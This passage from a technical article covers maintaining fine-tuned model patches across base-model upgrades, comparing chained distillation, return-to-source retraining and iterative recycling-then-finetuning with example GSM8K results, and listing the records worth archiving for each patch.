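| Chain, 26 per cent of answers are borderline and each upgrade settles them by a coin toss | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Return to the source, each new model loses 13 per cent | 87 | 87 | 87 |

When each upgrade corrects 17 per cent of wrong answers, overall accuracy falls only from 58.9 to about 57.4 per cent over three upgrades. A developer who tracks only accuracy would therefore see little sign that 28 per cent of the correct answers that users originally relied on are now wrong.

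The coin-toss case is included because flips probably aren't spread evenly. An answer that survives one upgrade is more likely to be one the model gives with high confidence, so later upgrades may do less damage than the first.

The last row is based on the assumption that returning to the source works equally well however far the new base is from the old one. Heirloom's flip rates give this some support because they were about as low on three generation changes as on the refresh, but none of those tests skipped a generation.

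Errors can also build up before any answer changes. Suppose the first patched model gives a film the tag "dark comedy" with probability 0.60 and "violence" with 0.40, and each migration cuts the odds of "dark comedy" by 18 per cent. Its probability falls to 0.55, then 0.50, then 0.45, and the third migration changes the tag. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor sees three small shifts of about the same size. Comparing each new model with the first patched model's saved probabilities would reveal the drift earlier. If the shifts were in random directions, they would partly cancel.

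A lost special case is harder to recover. Suppose each migration's prompt set has a 90 per cent chance of including the recalled battery, and that the student learns the warning whenever it does. The warning then has a 73 per cent chance of surviving three chained migrations. Once one model in the chain has lost it, later prompts about the battery only train its successors to omit it. A developer who returns to the source at every upgrade has a 90 per cent chance of transferring the warning each time, and can restore a missing warning at the next upgrade by adding the prompt.

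Repeated copying doesn't always make a model worse. Chen and colleagues cite research on born-again networks, in which a student trained on its teacher's training examples can match or exceed the teacher.

### What a return to the source requires

A short edit request is the easiest source to keep. The original training data is also a good source because it doesn't depend on any old model, but the developer may have no right to keep it. If the source is the first patched model, the developer has to archive its base, its adapter, and software that can run the model. At two bytes per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter base takes up about 8 gigabytes.

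Someone who rents the model may not have that option. According to tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026), OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform. By January 2027, customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs, and their existing fine-tuned models will run only as long as the base models do. A customer who wants to use such a model as a teacher has to collect its answers before its base model is shut down.

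A developer can use saved answers in place of the old model. Heirloom's label probabilities for 128 films take up about 3.8 kilobytes. Full next-token distributions for 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take up about 30 gigabytes with Qwen3's vocabulary and two bytes per probability, and they would be specific to the old tokenizer. The same answers stored as text take up less than a megabyte and work with any tokenizer. However, saved answers cover only the prompts the developer thought to include, and nobody can run new ones once the old model is gone.

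Privacy may rule out this kind of archive. Heirloom deletes the teacher's outputs after each migration and replaces the old adapter with the new one. Keeping the outputs would undo much of the benefit of deleting the user's tags, because for stored films they mostly reproduce those tags. If a phone repeated Heirloom's procedure at every upgrade, it would produce a chain. Chen and colleagues tested only single upgrades and left successive ones to later work.

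Returning to the original data for each upgrade keeps one upgrade's losses from becoming the next upgrade's training targets, but it doesn't prevent regressions. Echterhoff and colleagues found negative flips when they retrained task adapters on the same data for each new base.

The first patched model can also go out of date as a source. If someone keeps tagging films after the first upgrade, that model has no information about their newer preferences. The developer could then use its answers for the older films, and either the later tags or the current model's answers for the newer ones. The first patched model's mistakes also come back at every upgrade until somebody corrects them in the saved answers.

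The distance between versions matters much more when weights are reused. In the OLMo 2 tests by Lin and colleagues, the first checkpoint's diff vector made the last checkpoint worse, while the diff vector from its nearest neighbour improved it. Simply adding the patch to each version in turn wouldn't help, because if the developer adds a patch Δ to the second base and then subtracts that base to get the patch for the third, the result is Δ again. The patch adapts to the newer bases only if the developer trains it at each step.

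### Recycling-then-finetuning

Lin and colleagues propose a procedure that trains the patch again at every release. They call it iterative recycling-then-finetuning:

1. Fine-tune the first base, M₁, to get the patched model M₁*.
2. When the next base, M₂, arrives, add the diff vector M₁* − M₁ to it and fine-tune the sum to get M₂*.
3. Compute the new diff vector, M₂* − M₂, add it to M₃, and continue in the same way.

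In general,

Mᵢ* = fine-tune( Mᵢ + (Mᵢ₋₁* − Mᵢ₋₁) )

Each round's starting weights inherit what earlier rounds added, because the diff vector contains those changes. But every round trains on the same original labelled examples, so it can correct a fault inherited from an earlier round. A chain of distilled models can't do this without outside data.

The test used the five OLMo 2 7B checkpoints and the same 220,000 mathematics examples as the single-step experiments. The rounds weren't brief touch-ups. Each ran for 30,000 steps in batches of eight, or slightly more than one pass through the examples. The comparison method, direct recycling, also adds a diff vector and then fine-tunes, but it takes the vector from a plain fine-tune of the previous checkpoint, so nothing accumulates. These are the GSM8K scores:

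| | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Direct recycling, then fine-tuning | 62.7 | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Iterative recycling, then fine-tuning | 67.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 |

The first two checkpoints are missing because the two recycling methods are identical up to that point.

After four upgrades, the iterative method was still 1.9 points ahead of plain fine-tuning, so the repeated upgrades showed no sign of causing cumulative damage. The method's advantage over direct recycling is less certain. It led by 4.3 points at checkpoint 3, trailed by 0.3 at checkpoint 4 and led by 0.3 at checkpoint 5. The last two differences are about four test problems each.

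The amount of training could explain much of the gain. By checkpoint 3, the iterative model's diff vector reflects three rounds of training on the same examples, compared with two for direct recycling and one for plain fine-tuning. A fairer control would be to fine-tune checkpoint 3 for three rounds without a transferred diff vector, which Lin and colleagues don't report.

Both recycling methods also learned faster than plain fine-tuning, and the iterative method was the more efficient of the two. A developer could therefore stop each round of fine-tuning early to save compute.

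Lin and colleagues report results for the iterative method on only one architecture and one skill, measured by GSM8K, so they don't show whether repeated rounds on the same examples gradually damage other abilities. The procedure also stops at the first generation change, when the developer can no longer add the diff vector to the new base. The developer would then have to retrain or distil, and could start a new series of diff vectors from the result.

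### Relabelling across Qwen generations

Chen and Zhang's *UpgradeBench* (2026) studies upgrades of specialised models across successive Qwen generations. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of its findings, a developer who kept the inputs but not the correct answers can have the old model relabel the inputs, and training on those labels can approach the results of retraining on the correct answers.

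Relabelling did less well in Heirloom's test, where movie-tagging accuracy was about two to five points lower than with retraining. Using top labels also caused more negative flips than using full label probabilities, a difference that would matter more over several upgrades. At the test's flip rates, three migrations would preserve 47 to 55 per cent of the correct answers with top labels and 61 to 66 per cent with full probabilities, assuming no lost answers came back.

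A developer can label the inputs once with the first patched model, save the labels, and train every later base on them, instead of having each patched model label the inputs for the next.

### Mixing the two designs

A developer can also use a low-compute method for most upgrades and return to the source occasionally. *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh* (2025) describes a similar schedule for models that find the relevant files in a changing code repository. Teams train a new adapter from scratch after a major release or a large code reorganisation, and make incremental updates in between. This is only an analogy, because the repository changes rather than the base model.

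A generation change is a natural time to return to a patch's source, because the old weights probably won't fit the new model. Between generation changes, the developer could reuse the diff vector with some training or distil from the latest patched model. They could return to the source early if agreement with the first teacher falls below a set level.

### What to keep for each patch

A chain that begins to fail can return to the source only if the source still exists. These records cover the routes that a later upgrade might need:

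| Record | What to save | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Edit request | The prompt, the new answer, the answer it replaced, a date and a source | Repeating the edit, or dropping it once it is out of date |
| Intended scope | Where the patch should and shouldn't apply, with near misses and rare triggers | Choosing prompts for the patch and for the retention term |
| Prompts | Plain text, including any system prompt | Putting the same questions to any later model |
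| Teacher outputs | Probabilities listed by label name, or answers as text | Distilling after the old model has gone |
| Regression tests | Prompts with verified answers that no training run uses | Counting flips against both the first and the latest patched model |
| Base version | A hash of the weights, the tokenizer, and the adapter's rank, scaling and target layers | Running the old model again, or subtracting the old base |

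The list should also include the original training data, if the developer is allowed to keep it. For an edit or a classification task, the other records together usually take up far less space than the base model.

The base version needs an exact identifier, such as a hash of the weight files, because a provider can release new weights under an old name. tianpan.co's *The Adapter Compatibility Cliff* (2026) warns that a team's monitoring may show nothing unusual when an adapter runs on the wrong base. Software that checks the hash before loading an adapter would catch the mismatch.

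The developer should store verified answers separately from the teacher's outputs. If the two share a file, a later developer can't tell which answers a person checked and which came from the old model.

Regression tests also need maintenance. *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh* scores questions separately by whether the right answer involves changed files, unchanged files, or both. A test set for a factual patch could use the same split, so that replacing an outdated answer doesn't count as a regression. The tests also become less informative each time the developer uses them to choose settings or turns a failed test into a training prompt. The developer can keep part of the set independent of those choices by adding a few new tests at every upgrade and checking their answers while the old patched model still runs.
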